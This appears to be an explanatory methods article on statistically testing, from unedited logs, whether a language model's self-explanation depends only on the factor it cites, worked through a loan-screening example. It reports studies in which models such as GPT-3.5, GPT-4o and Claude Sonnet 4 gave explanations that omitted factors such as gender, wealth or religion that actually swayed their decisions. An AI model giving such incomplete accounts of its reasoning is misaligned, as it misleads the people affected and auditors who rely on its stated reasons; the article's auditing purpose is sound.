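# Testing on natural data whether a model's explanation depends only on the factor it cites

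## What is tested, and why without editing the input

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give reasons for their answers. For example, a model that screens loan applications may turn one down and add, "I refused because of low income." Researchers call such a statement a self-explanation. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what led to the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are usually plausible but that their faithfulness is doubtful.

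Reading an explanation closely cannot establish that it is faithful, but researchers can look for signs of unfaithfulness statistically. They can collect many inputs with the model's answers and explanations, then check whether the explanations vary with anything in the input that they leave out. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it works on natural data, meaning inputs as they occur, whose properties the researcher has not set or altered.

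### Two claims in one explanation

The explanation "I refused because of low income" states that income mattered and implies by omission that the applicant's address, name and spelling did not. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Walk the Talk?* and give an example where the implication is false. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time.

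Some notation makes the two claims testable. Let E, the explanation variable, be whatever the researcher records about the explanation; for the loans, whether it blames income. Let D be the decision, C the cited factor (income), and U an uncited factor whose influence is in doubt, say the area where the applicant lives. W stands for other measured properties of the application, such as credit score or loan size, which may go along with C or U. If the explanation means what it appears to mean, E shows selective dependence: it varies with C and, once C is fixed, with nothing else in the input. For any particular U that leaves two things to check:

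1. E varies with C.
2. E is independent of U given C, written E ⟂ U | C.

Neither condition is enough alone. A model that cited income in every explanation would satisfy the second condition, because the cited factor would never change, but its explanations would be worthless.

### Four hundred loan applications

The second condition is an instance of conditional independence. E and U are conditionally independent given C if, among inputs with the same C, the distribution of E (how often each value occurs) is the same for every value of U. In symbols, P(E | C, U) = P(E | C).

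A model decides 400 invented loan applications, half from people with low incomes and half from people with high ones, and explains every decision. In an explanation, it can cite low income as a reason against an applicant it still approves, or describe a high income as too low for the loan.

| Income (C) | Area (U) | Applications | Explanation blames income (E) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 160 | 128 | 80% |
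| Low | B | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| High | A | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| High | B | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Both | A | 200 | 132 | 66% |
| Both | B | 200 | 48 | 24% |

Within each income band, the rate of E is the same in both areas. It is 80% for low incomes (128/160 and 32/40) and 10% for high incomes (4/40 and 16/160). The last two rows differ by 42 percentage points only because the areas have different mixes of incomes, so on their own they would wrongly suggest that the explanations depend on where people live. Four fifths of the applicants from A have low incomes, so the rate for A is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%. In B only one fifth do, so the rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. This is confounding, an association between U and E that arises because another property, here income, is associated with U and affects E. E varies strongly with C, from 80% to 10%. Both conditions therefore hold, and as far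 as area is concerned these explanations are selectively dependent on income.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent definition in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*: once C is fixed, the joint distribution of E and U is the product of their separate distributions. In the low-income band, for example, the explanation cites income for 80% of applicants, 80% of applicants live in A, and both are true of 128 out of 200, or 64%, which is 0.8 × 0.8. He and colleagues also note that when C takes only a few values, the problem reduces to ordinary independence testing. Here, that means comparing the areas within the low band, then within the high band. Using exact incomes would make testing much harder, because hardly any two applicants would have the same income.

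Real records rarely come out this even. Suppose the explanations had cited income for 131 of the 160 low-income applicants from A and 29 of the 40 from B, or 82% against 73%. Chance can produce a gap like this even when the explanations don't depend on area, just as a fair coin seldom gives exactly 50 heads in 100 throws. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to attribute to chance.

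The rule starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is kept unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is E ⟂ U | C, so the explanation gets the benefit of the doubt. Rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true is a type I error, or false alarm. The level of a test is the upper limit set on the probability of this error, often 5% by convention. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false.

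A rule that never rejects has no false alarms but also no power, so both have to be considered. In the low-income band, a simple rule with a level of about 5% rejects when the areas' rates differ by more than about 14 points, so it would not reject on the nine-point gap above. If the true rates were 80% in A and 60% in B, it would reject in roughly three samples out of four. If they were 80% and 75%, it would reject in only about one in eight. With only 40 low-income applicants from B, a failure to reject is therefore very weak evidence against a small difference.

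### The explanation and the decision

E ⟂ U | C is a hypothesis about what the explanation varies with. It is easily confused with D ⟂ U | C, which is about what the decision varied with, but either can hold while the other fails.

The explanations could stay exactly as in the table while the model refuses 120 of the 160 low-income applicants from A (75%) but only 20 of the 40 from B (50%). E would still be independent of area given income, but the decisions would not. The model would give people with the same income the same reason at the same rate, but refuse those from A more often. A test on E alone would not detect this.

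*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real pair of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4 was given two versions of a loan application that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other. Both explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, and neither cited religion. In the rejection, the model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern; in the approval, it said good creditworthiness outweighed it. If E records only whether the explanation cites the debt ratio, E is the same in both cases while D flips. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a small effect. Among the responses where the decision flipped, only 12.4% cited religion as a reason.

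The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the model refuses 60% of low-income applicants in each area, but its explanations cite low income for 90% of those refused in A and 60% of those refused in B, and a thin credit history for the rest. At a given income, area does not affect who gets a loan, but it does affect which reason applicants are given. Rejecting E ⟂ U | C here would show that the explanation "because of low income" does not depend on income alone, so a reader should not take it at face value. The rejection would not show that the lender treats the two areas differently.

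The test on E bears on whether similar cases get similar reasons, and only the test on D bears on whether the decision depended on the cited factor and not on U. The second question is closer to what most people want from an explanation, and to what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call completeness, the requirement that a model's stated reasoning disclose all the critical causes of its conclusion. The test on E is still useful because people also rely on the explanation, and because a mismatch between the two outputs is informative. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that in a faithful explanation the pieces of the input must contribute similarly to the answer and to the explanation. If we apply this to properties instead of words, a U that affects only one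 of D and E is a warning sign. Parcalabescu and Frank add that agreement proves much less, since outputs can be consistent with each other without reflecting the computation behind them.

Many studies combine the two sides in a single score. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines influence as whether an edit to the input changes D, and mention as whether the explanation cites the edit, and rewards a model when the two agree. Matton and colleagues correlate the size of each property's effect on the answer with how often explanations cite it. A single score makes models easy to rank but can hide which side went wrong. One of Matton and colleagues' questions described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on the answers (on a scale where 0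 means no change), but none of the explanations gave it as a reason. The men's tasks had an effect of only 0.03, but all of the explanations cited them. The explanations left out a factor that mattered and cited one that hardly did, and these two faults have different remedies.

Self-explanations do carry information about a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well other models could predict a model's behaviour on altered questions, with and without its explanation in view. The explanations helped for every model studied, and for the best performers they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were badly misleading. In one case, a model chose to swerve after the pedestrians' genders were swapped, contradicting the explanation it had given. Because explanations are usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, they are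 worth testing factor by factor.

### Why not simply edit the input

The natural way to test either hypothesis is to change U, keep everything else the same, and ask the model again. When this is possible, it is the better experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they had the neutral names "a" and "b".

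Income on a loan form is about as easy to edit as a parameter name. Arcuschin and colleagues generated pairs of applications that differed in one property and had another model judge whether anything else relevant had changed. Changing the stated income from $210,000 to $90,000 left age, job, location and credit score unchanged, and the judge accepted every such pair it checked. The judge rejected 39 of the 191 properties tried on loan applications, which are short and consist largely of separate fields, but 167 of the 257 tried on résumés. Across all three tasks, it rejected 235 of 556 properties, or 42%.

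In the rejected cases, the editing model changed more than the intended factor. To make a résumé shorter, it cut accomplishments, which also made the résumé worse. To make a school less prestigious, it replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with an associate degree from a community college. To make a candidate older, it added jobs from twenty years ago, which also added seniority and experience. The editor could surely have kept the degree level fixed, but the age case is harder to fix because an older candidate with no extra years of work is unusual. Filtering the edits also helps only up to a point, because the judge's ratings came within one point of a human's, on a five-point scale, in 80% of the pairs checked.

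The clumsy edits raise a more basic question about what "keep everything else the same" should mean. Some properties cause others. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes a change in one property through a causal graph to the properties downstream of it before a model writes the new text. This preserves the causal relations, but the new text may then differ from the original in more than one respect. Other properties are only correlated. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without that emotion would be. Area has the same problem. If an edit moves an applicant from area A to area B, the rent, the commute and the local employer should change too, or the file stops making sense. Matton and colleagues assume that each property can change without affecting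 the others, and they concede that their method sometimes fails when properties are correlated.

A file that no longer makes sense after editing is itself a problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that altered inputs, especially unnatural ones, can trigger behaviour that the original would not, such as a refusal to answer. Inputs written by a language model may contain patterns that affect another model's answer, and models may prefer text in their own style. Even removing a comma can change an answer. These are reasons for caution, but they do not discredit every edited input, and the renamed parameters above are still a sound edit. After a heavy rewrite, though, it can be hard to tell whether U or the rewriting changed the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank avoid hand-crafted edits by measuring how much each piece of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. However, they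 estimate those contributions by masking random subsets of the input, so the model still has to run on fragments that nobody would submit.

Sometimes editing the input is impossible because only a record of past behavior exists. For example, an auditor may receive a lender's log of last year's decisions and explanations after the lender has replaced the model. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give a similar example from outside AI, asking whether rapport-building language from therapists improves their patients' mental health. A patient can't go through the same session again with different words.

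Leaving the input unedited makes it harder to isolate the effect of area. If only the area is changed, any change in the output must come from the area, but existing applicants from A and B differ in many ways at once. In the 400 applications, holding income fixed removed the whole 42-point gap because income was the only other factor in the example. In real data, applicants from the two areas would also differ in credit scores, loan sizes and employers.

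## Turning explanations and inputs into variables

The 400 loan applications came as a finished table, with columns for income, area and the reason given. A real log contains text, so somebody has to decide which columns the table should have and fill them in. Mistakes at this stage can look exactly like an unfaithful explanation.

### Listing and labelling the factors

C comes from the explanations, and candidates for U and W come from the inputs. On a loan form, most of these candidates are fields. Résumés and patient histories have no such fields, so researchers often ask a language model to propose the factors. Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the distinct factors in each question along with their values. For an exam question about a woman with HIV, it listed nine, including her age, her employment, her viral load and how often she skipped her medication. Some lists included the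 same factor under two names. For a man with chest pain, "reason for the medical visit" and "symptoms" had identical values. A researcher has to merge such duplicates, because if one serves as C and the other as U, U never varies once C is fixed, and its effect can't be tested.

Arcuschin and colleagues proposed factors for a whole dataset at once. They sorted the inputs into ten clusters of similar texts, took three from each, and asked a model what in these 30 inputs might influence a decision. The model saw no decisions or explanations, and the 30 inputs were only 1–2% of each dataset. Both restrictions are good practice, because a factor chosen for looking suspicious in some data will tend to look suspicious again when tested on the same data. For loans, the procedure produced 256 candidates, of which 65 were duplicates. A factor that nobody proposes goes untested and may also be an unmeasured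 confounder.

Next, every input needs a value for every factor. Income can be copied from the form, but "sounds experienced" takes a judgment by a person or a model. Whoever labels the inputs should not see the explanations. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of variables that language models label from text, warns that a reader who sees the outcome will code the text differently. With loans, a labeller would be strongly tempted to copy the explanation, which may say "low income" outright. If the labeller did so, E would be the same for everyone in a labelled band, and no test could reject the hypothesis that E depends only on the cited factor.

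### Coding what an explanation cites

Suppose an explanation reads, "Income is modest but sufficient; I refused because of a thin credit history." It mentions income, but not as a reason for the refusal. Whether that counts as citing income depends on the coding rule.

Arcuschin and colleagues, whose pipeline edits inputs to find biases that explanations omit, count a factor as cited if the explanation names it, paraphrases it or refers to it implicitly, even if the explanation dismisses it as "not a factor". This suits their purpose, since a dismissed factor is not hidden from the reader. But they also say that merely stating a factor, for instance by repeating the input, does not count, and the two rules can conflict. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, sometimes noted an applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". This is a citation under the first rule,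 but in discussing their paper's limitations, the researchers treat such cases as errors by the automated coder.

A three-way code avoids the problem. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) had GPT-4.1 read each chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and sort it into "relied", "discarded" or "unmentioned". "Discarded" means that the factor came up but the model would have given the same answer without it, and "relied" means that the model gave its answer at least partly because of the factor. Only "relied" counts as faithful. One of their datasets consists of unedited photographs of celebrities, in which blond hair is more common among women. When asked whether the hair was blond, many models mentioned gender but none said they used it, so coding for mentions would have counted many citations of gender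 where coding for reliance counted none.

Reliance fits the hypothesis E ⟂ U | C better, because the hypothesis is about the reason given. Still, it takes almost no extra work to record all three values and check whether the result changes when "discarded" counts as a citation.

The choice of coder can matter as much as the choice of rule. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three automated coders on the same 10,276 chains of thought, all from cases where a model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The first coder, a list of 38 search patterns, counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint. The second added a panel of three language models to the same list and counted 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer and counted 69.7%.

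The disagreements are much larger than those totals suggest. For sycophancy hints, where someone such as a professor suggests the answer, the panel version found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. The panel version alone found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and Claude alone in two. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.06. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under one coder and seventh under the other. Young attributes the gap to one coder counting mentions and the other counting reliance, and does not call either wrong.

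Automated coders do better when the rule is fixed. Arcuschin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the coder in their bias-detection pipeline. Two of them also coded 100 responses by hand and agreed with a kappa of 0.74. GPT-5-mini matched the human consensus on 84% of these responses (kappa 0.67), and GPT-4.1-mini matched it on 90% (kappa 0.79). GPT-5-mini erred on 10% of the responses the humans found clear and 33% of those they found doubtful, and it leaned towards reporting citations that were not there. Matton and colleagues checked 20 coded explanations for their nurse example by hand and found no errors. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a coder that gets one explanation in ten wrong would pass such a check about 12% of the time.

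Coding errors that are equally common in both areas don't create a false gap between them, but they shrink real gaps, so the test loses power. Suppose the coder misses 10% of the explanations that blame income and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. A true rate of 80% in both areas becomes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% in both, and any real gap shrinks by a fifth. Errors that depend on the area are more dangerous because they can create a false gap. Suppose the coder wrongly flags none but catches 95% of the explanations that blame income in A and only 80% in B, perhaps because the explanations for B are worded differently. A true low-income rate of 80% in both areas then becomes 76% in A and 64% in B. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this, so the hand check should cover each area separately.

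### Yes or no, a score, or the whole text

A yes/no E is the easiest to test and interpret, but it discards a lot of information. In the religion example, if E records only whether the explanation cites the debt ratio, two opposite framings of the ratio get the same value.

A score keeps more information than a label. It could be the coder's estimated probability that the explanation cites income, or a rating of how heavily the explanation relies on it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that regressions that combine model and human labels can become more efficient if the researcher keeps the model's probabilities instead of only its most likely label.

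An embedding keeps the most information from an explanation. It is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. It would probably distinguish the two framings of the debt ratio, but it also reflects everything else in the text. If an explanation begins by restating that the applicant lives in area B, its embedding varies with area even though area was no part of the reason. Approvals and refusals also read differently, so the embedding carries information about D, and a test on it may reject because the decisions depend on area. A rejection is also harder to interpret than one with a yes/no E, because someone must still find out what differed between the explanations.

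### Repeated samples from one input

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same application can receive different explanations on different runs. Matton and colleagues therefore collected 50 responses to each question and used the citation rate, the share of responses whose explanations cited a given factor. For the bake-sale question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations cited the men's tasks in 55% of responses. A single run would have shown only whether one explanation cited them.

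Ten runs on each of 400 applications give 4,000 explanations but not 4,000 independent observations, because the ten runs on an application share the same applicant, wording and any oddities in the file. If something unusual in one application makes the model cite income, the model will probably cite income on most of the ten runs.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strong this effect can be when models judge whether an answer matches a reference. Seven models rated each item ten times. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, the correlation ρ between two ratings of the same item lay between 0.50 and 0.93. N ratings are then worth

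N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For N = 10 and ρ = 0.5 that is 10/5.5, or 1.8, and at the highest correlation it is 1.07. Further runs hardly help, since the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5. Explanations may be more or less alike than these ratings, so ρ has to be estimated afresh for each log.

Ignoring the correlation makes the test raise too many false alarms. Counting ten runs on one applicant as ten separate applicants would lower the simple rule's cut-off for the low-income band from about 14 points to 4.4. If ρ is 0.5, the correct cut-off is about 10 points, and using 4.4 instead raises a false alarm about 40% of the time rather than 5%.

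The simplest remedy is to use one explanation per input. Averaging each input's runs into a citation rate discards less data and still makes the input the unit of analysis. A researcher who wants to keep every run can fit a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate citation tendency for each input, or use a test that always keeps the runs from one input together. Near-duplicate inputs, such as two applications from the same person, shouldn't be treated as independent either. Nor should repeated judgments from the coder, since asking it ten times about one explanation mostly produces the same answer.

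### When the income label is wrong

Errors in E mostly cost power. Errors in C are worse, because they can produce a rejection when the explanations are perfectly selective.

In the earlier example of 400 applications, E ⟂ U | C holds exactly. Suppose the labeller puts 10% of the low incomes in the high band and 10% of the high incomes in the low band, regardless of area or explanation. Area A has 160 low-income applicants, of whom 144 are labelled correctly, and 40 high-income applicants, of whom 4 are labelled low. The labelled low band in A therefore has 148 members. The explanation cites income for 80% of the 144 and 10% of the 4, which makes 115.2 + 0.4 = 115.6 on average, or 78% of 148. In B, 36 low-income applicants are labelled correctly and 16 high-income applicants are labelled low, so the explanation cites income for an average of 28.8 + 1.6 = 30.4 out of 52, or 58%.

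| Labelled income | Area | Applications | Truly low | Explanation blames income | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 148 | 144 | 115.6 | 78% |
| Low | B | 52 | 36 | 30.4 | 58% |
| High | A | 52 | 16 | 16.4 | 32% |
| High | B | 148 | 4 | 17.6 | 12% |

Each band now shows a false gap of about 20 points between the areas. The labeller is equally accurate in both areas, but the purity of each band differs between them. In A, 97% of those labelled low really are low, compared with 69% in B. Multiplying this 28-point difference by the 70 points between the true rates (80% and 10%) gives the 20-point gap. In effect, the labels hold income only partly fixed, so incomes within a band still differ between the areas. If A and B had the same mix of incomes, the false gap would vanish.

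The simple rule would reject in the labelled low band in about three out of four samples. More data makes this worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, the false gap is only 2.5 points, which the rule would rarely detect in 400 applications. But in a log a hundred times as long, a gap of 1.4 points is enough for the rule to reject.

Random error in C leaves confounding behind, so C deserves the most careful labels. Random errors in E or U, by contrast, fit the usual account, given in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), that random annotation error weakens observed associations and systematic error biases them. Labeling errors also cause problems outside invented examples. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that regressions on uncorrected model labels had type I error rates of 30–38% where the nominal level was 5%.

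### Remedies and their limits

**Checking labels by hand** works best in the cells where errors are concentrated. A random check of 50 applications would find about five errors, too few to fix much. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends sampling each cell of the table separately. Here, the two cells with 52 applications together contain 32 of the 40 errors, and correcting the labels in those 104 files cuts the false gap from 20 points to under 2. This only works if the file contains enough information to determine the correct label. For a factor such as "sounds professional", there may be no correct label.

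A second labeller helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two labellers each err 10% of the time, independently, and the researcher keeps only the applications on which they agree. That discards 18% of the data, leaves an error rate of 1.2% and reduces the gap to about 3 points. If both misread the same files, for example by mistaking monthly pay for annual pay, their agreement won't reveal those errors. Running one model twice is a poor substitute for a second labeller because repeated ratings agree so closely. Zhang and Martinez tried a standard statistical model that infers error rates from repeated ratings alone, assuming that the ratings are independent given the truth. It underestimated the total error in all 42 settings. Their own version allows for the correlation and does much better, but in general it needs at least five ratings per item.

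The researcher can also keep the labels and correct the estimates. In A, if L is the true number of low incomes, the labelled number is 0.9L + 0.1(200 − L) = 148, so L = 160. The same correction for explanations that cite income (115.6 in the labelled low band, 132 in all of A) gives 128. The corrected rate is 128/160, or 80%, and B also comes out at 80%. But if the researcher believes the error rate is 5% when it is 10%, a gap of 12 points between A and B remains. The calculation also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to E once true income is fixed. *Who Is the Regression About?* shows how this assumption can fail. The remote job postings that a language model missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught, and this difference accounted for roughly two thirds of the bias.

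Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning require no assumptions about how the labeller errs. Both use machine labels for every input and trusted human labels for a random subset, which they use to correct the estimate. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, one correction of this general kind brought the type I error back to its nominal level with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000, analysing only the human-labelled cases gave the best balance of false alarms and missed effects. These methods correct rates and regression coefficients, but they don't correct the labels of individual applications, which many other tests need.

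### When the record is coarser than the input

Labels with no errors can still leave the same kind of gap. The model receives an exact income, but the table may record only a band. Suppose that in both areas the explanations cite income for 90% of applicants earning under $20,000 and 60% of those earning between $20,000 and $40,000, and the table lists all of them as "low". If three quarters of the low-income applicants in A belong to the poorer group but only one quarter in B, the explanations cite income for 82.5% of low-income applicants in A and 67.5% in B. This 15-point gap comes entirely from income differences within the "low" band.

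Narrower bands shrink the gap but leave fewer applicants in each. Recording the exact income removes the gap in principle, but so few applicants match exactly that the test has to rely on a model of how E changes with income. Recording C more finely than the tested model uses it creates no such gap and only reduces the test's power. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to store the exact figure and group it later.

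The scale should also match the factor the explanation cites. "Income too low for a loan of this size" cites the ratio of income to loan size, which could still vary with area even if income were held fixed to the dollar.

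## Choosing what to condition on in naturally occurring data

Once the table has its columns, the researcher has to choose the conditioning set, the variables to hold fixed when comparing explanations across areas. Applicants from two real areas differ in much more than income, but holding as many properties fixed as possible is often a mistake, for reasons that depend on which variables affect which others.

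### From the applicant's life to the explanation

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the loans, the graph starts with the applicant's circumstances, which lie outside the text. Someone who grew up poor may be more likely to live in area A, have a low income and need a large loan, so one circumstance can make U, C and W correlated. Arrows run from the circumstances to these properties of the application, and from the properties to D and E. If the model explains itself after deciding, another arrow runs from D to E. The arrow from U to E is the one in doubt.

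Confounding appears in the graph as a backdoor path, which runs from U back to one of its causes and then forward to E. In this example, a backdoor path runs from area back to upbringing, then forward through income to the explanation. Holding income fixed blocks this path.

In many observational studies, the worst backdoor paths run through something nobody recorded. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, give the example of a person's occupation, which may affect both smoking and life expectancy but may not be recorded. Language models are an easier case because outside factors can affect their output only through their input. An applicant's upbringing, for example, can affect the model's explanation only through what the application reveals. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the general point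 that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding properties are related in the world. The researcher therefore doesn't need a record of a common cause, provided they account for the other inputs through which it affects the output.

The input has to cover everything the model receives, including the lender's instructions. If the lender rewrote those instructions in June and most applications from A came later, the date is a confounder, and reading the applications would not reveal it.

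With the instructions and the model unchanged, all confounders lie in the text, but many of them have no column in the table. For example, nobody may have labelled how formal the writing is, or whether the applicant mentions a sick child. Holding the whole text fixed controls for every property, labelled or not, but it makes the test uninformative because every model passes. Two applications with identical text come from the same area, so U cannot vary, and their explanations differ only because the model samples randomly. E ⟂ U | text therefore holds even for a model that cites income for everybody in A and nobody in B.

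*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) describes the same problem for a researcher who wants to know whether polite emails get faster replies. Given the full text of an email, the probability that it is polite is either 0 or 1, so no polite email can be matched with a rude one that is otherwise the same.

### What a rejection counts against

Fortunately, the claim under test does not require the researcher to find every confounder. Suppose the explanations really depend on income alone. Then E is a function of C and of the randomness in the model's sampling, which has nothing to do with the applicant:

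E = g(C, noise).

Among applicants with the same income, E varies only because of noise, and the noise has the same distribution for every area, employer and loan size. So E is independent of every uncited property given C, however strongly those properties are correlated with income or with each other. The researcher doesn't need to condition on any W or know how the properties of the text affect one another.

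The argument works because "only income matters" is a much stronger claim than "area doesn't matter". *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) studied the weaker kind of claim, that a model's predictions would stay the same if one irrelevant property of the input changed. It found that, in ordinary data, such a model's predictions should be independent of the property under some causal graphs, but only once the true label is fixed under others. A researcher who assumes the wrong graph would therefore test the wrong condition.

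The stronger claim is easier to refute, but a refutation says less about the culprit. Take 200 low-income applicants, and suppose the explanations respond to loan size (W) and not at all to area:

| Loan size (W) | Area (U) | Applications | Explanation cites income | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | A | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Large | B | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Small | A | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Small | B | 30 | 15 | 50% |
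| Both | A | 160 | 128 | 80% |
| Both | B | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Three quarters of the applicants from A want large loans, compared with one quarter of those from B. This produces a gap of 20 points between the areas, which the simple rule from the earlier example would detect in about three samples out of four. The rejection would be correct, because the explanations cite low income but vary with something else among people with the same income. However, it would be wrong to conclude that they vary because of area.

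Confounding therefore doesn't excuse the explanation here, because a confounder in the text that affects E but isn't part of C is itself a relevant factor the explanation left out. Confounding is a valid defence only if the researcher has measured C badly or defined it too narrowly. If the explanations had cited income relative to loan size, loan size would have been part of C, and the table would show no fault.

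### Adding other properties to the conditioning set

Adding loan size to the conditioning set changes the hypothesis to E ⟂ U | C, W. In the table this holds exactly, at 90% in both areas for large loans and 50% in both for small ones. This helps the researcher locate the fault, because it shows that area doesn't matter once loan size is fixed. But a researcher who ran only this test would miss that the explanations leave out loan size, which moves them by 40 points, because the test can't detect dependence on a factor it holds fixed.

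Nothing is lost if W gets its own test. E is independent of U and W together, given C, exactly when two conditions hold:

1. E ⟂ W | C.
2. E ⟂ U | C, W.

In the example, condition 1 fails and condition 2 holds, which suggests that loan size is the cause. This only narrows the possible causes, since the real one could be an unlabelled property that correlates with loan size.

Adding W can also hide a real dependence on U. Suppose the explanations do depend on area, and W records which branch of the bank handled the application. If almost everybody in A uses one branch and almost everybody in B another, area hardly varies within a branch, and the test has little to compare. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish two meanings of "irrelevant". A property is functionally irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the output, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds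 no information about the output once all the other properties are known. They prove that the two are equivalent under certain conditions, including that the other properties do not determine the one in question. If the branch determines the area, area is conditionally irrelevant for any model, even one whose output depends only on area. The proof also assumes that the input determines the output, which is not true of a language model that samples its answers.

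Conversely, a dependence may appear only when W is held fixed. Suppose the model cites income for single applicants from A and married applicants from B, and for nobody else. If half the applicants in each area are married, the model cites income for 50% of applicants in both areas, and a test that holds only income fixed finds no difference. Among single applicants, the rates are 100% in A and 0% in B. Raskutti and colleagues use the same construction, with two coin flips, to show that a property can be unrelated to an outcome on its own but still matter in combination with another.

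In that example, moving any applicant to the other area would change the explanation, although E ⟂ U | C holds exactly. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves the general point for predictions. If a prediction would never change when some property changed, certain conditional independences must hold, but finding those independences does not show how often the prediction would change. Rejecting E ⟂ U | C therefore supports a firmer conclusion than failing to reject it, even with unlimited data.

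It makes sense to run the test with C alone first, because that test bears directly on what the explanation claims. W can then be added to find out what might be responsible for a gap. The researcher should choose W before seeing the results, because otherwise it is too easy to keep adding properties until the gap disappears.

### Adjectives and politicians

With text, even deciding what counts as a separate property can be hard. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that classifies news articles as positive or negative. Because writers choose different adjectives for different politicians, a model that seems to respond to adjectives could instead be responding to the politician, or to the topics that come up with that politician. In one example, a commentary on a speech by Donald Trump calls the performance "masterful" and the man "petty" and "vindictive". In the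 paper's causal graph, adjectives and politician both have arrows into the text, and a dashed line between adjectives and politician stands for a possible hidden common cause. The writer's politics could be one, since it affects both whom people write about and how harshly.

Suppose a model labels an article negative and explains that it did so because of the harsh adjectives. Here C is the adjectives and U is the politician. If the explanation depends only on the adjectives, then among articles with equally harsh adjectives, the model should cite them equally often whoever the article is about. If it cites them more often for Trump than for Reagan, the explanation probably depends on something else too. That other factor may not be the politician's identity, because articles about Trump may also be more recent, more sarcastic or more often about trials.

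Whether to hold topic fixed depends on what the researcher wants to test. Feder and colleagues distinguish the concept whose effect they want to measure from "control concepts", which should stay as they are, and they say that the choice of controls depends on one's model of the world. They also note that if someone deleted the politician's name, a classifier could probably still tell whom the article was about. In that sense the topics are part of what it means for an article to be about Trump. If the question is whether it matters that an article is about him, holding topic fixed removes part of the influence under test. But a test of whether the name itself matters has to hold topic fixed, or it will attribute the effect of the trials to the name. Both questions are reasonable, and the data can't settle which one to ask, so the researcher has to say which one the test addresses.

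### Factors that nobody labelled

Some properties of the text will have no label, however many controls the researcher adds. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, show that these unlabelled properties can bias the estimates for the labelled ones. Even with every other labelled property held fixed, a backdoor path can run from a labelled property back to the state of the world that produced the text, and from there through an unlabelled property to the model's output.

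To remedy this, they use a language model's numerical representation of the text, which should contain traces of the missing concepts. They subtract the part that the labelled concepts can predict linearly and add the rest to the analysis as "pseudo-concepts". On restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance, they hid some of the labels and compared the estimated effects with those from human-edited reviews. When they hid two labels instead of one, the average error for a BERT classifier rose from 1.10 to 1.29 with a method that used only the remaining labels, and from 0.99 to 1.02 with theirs.

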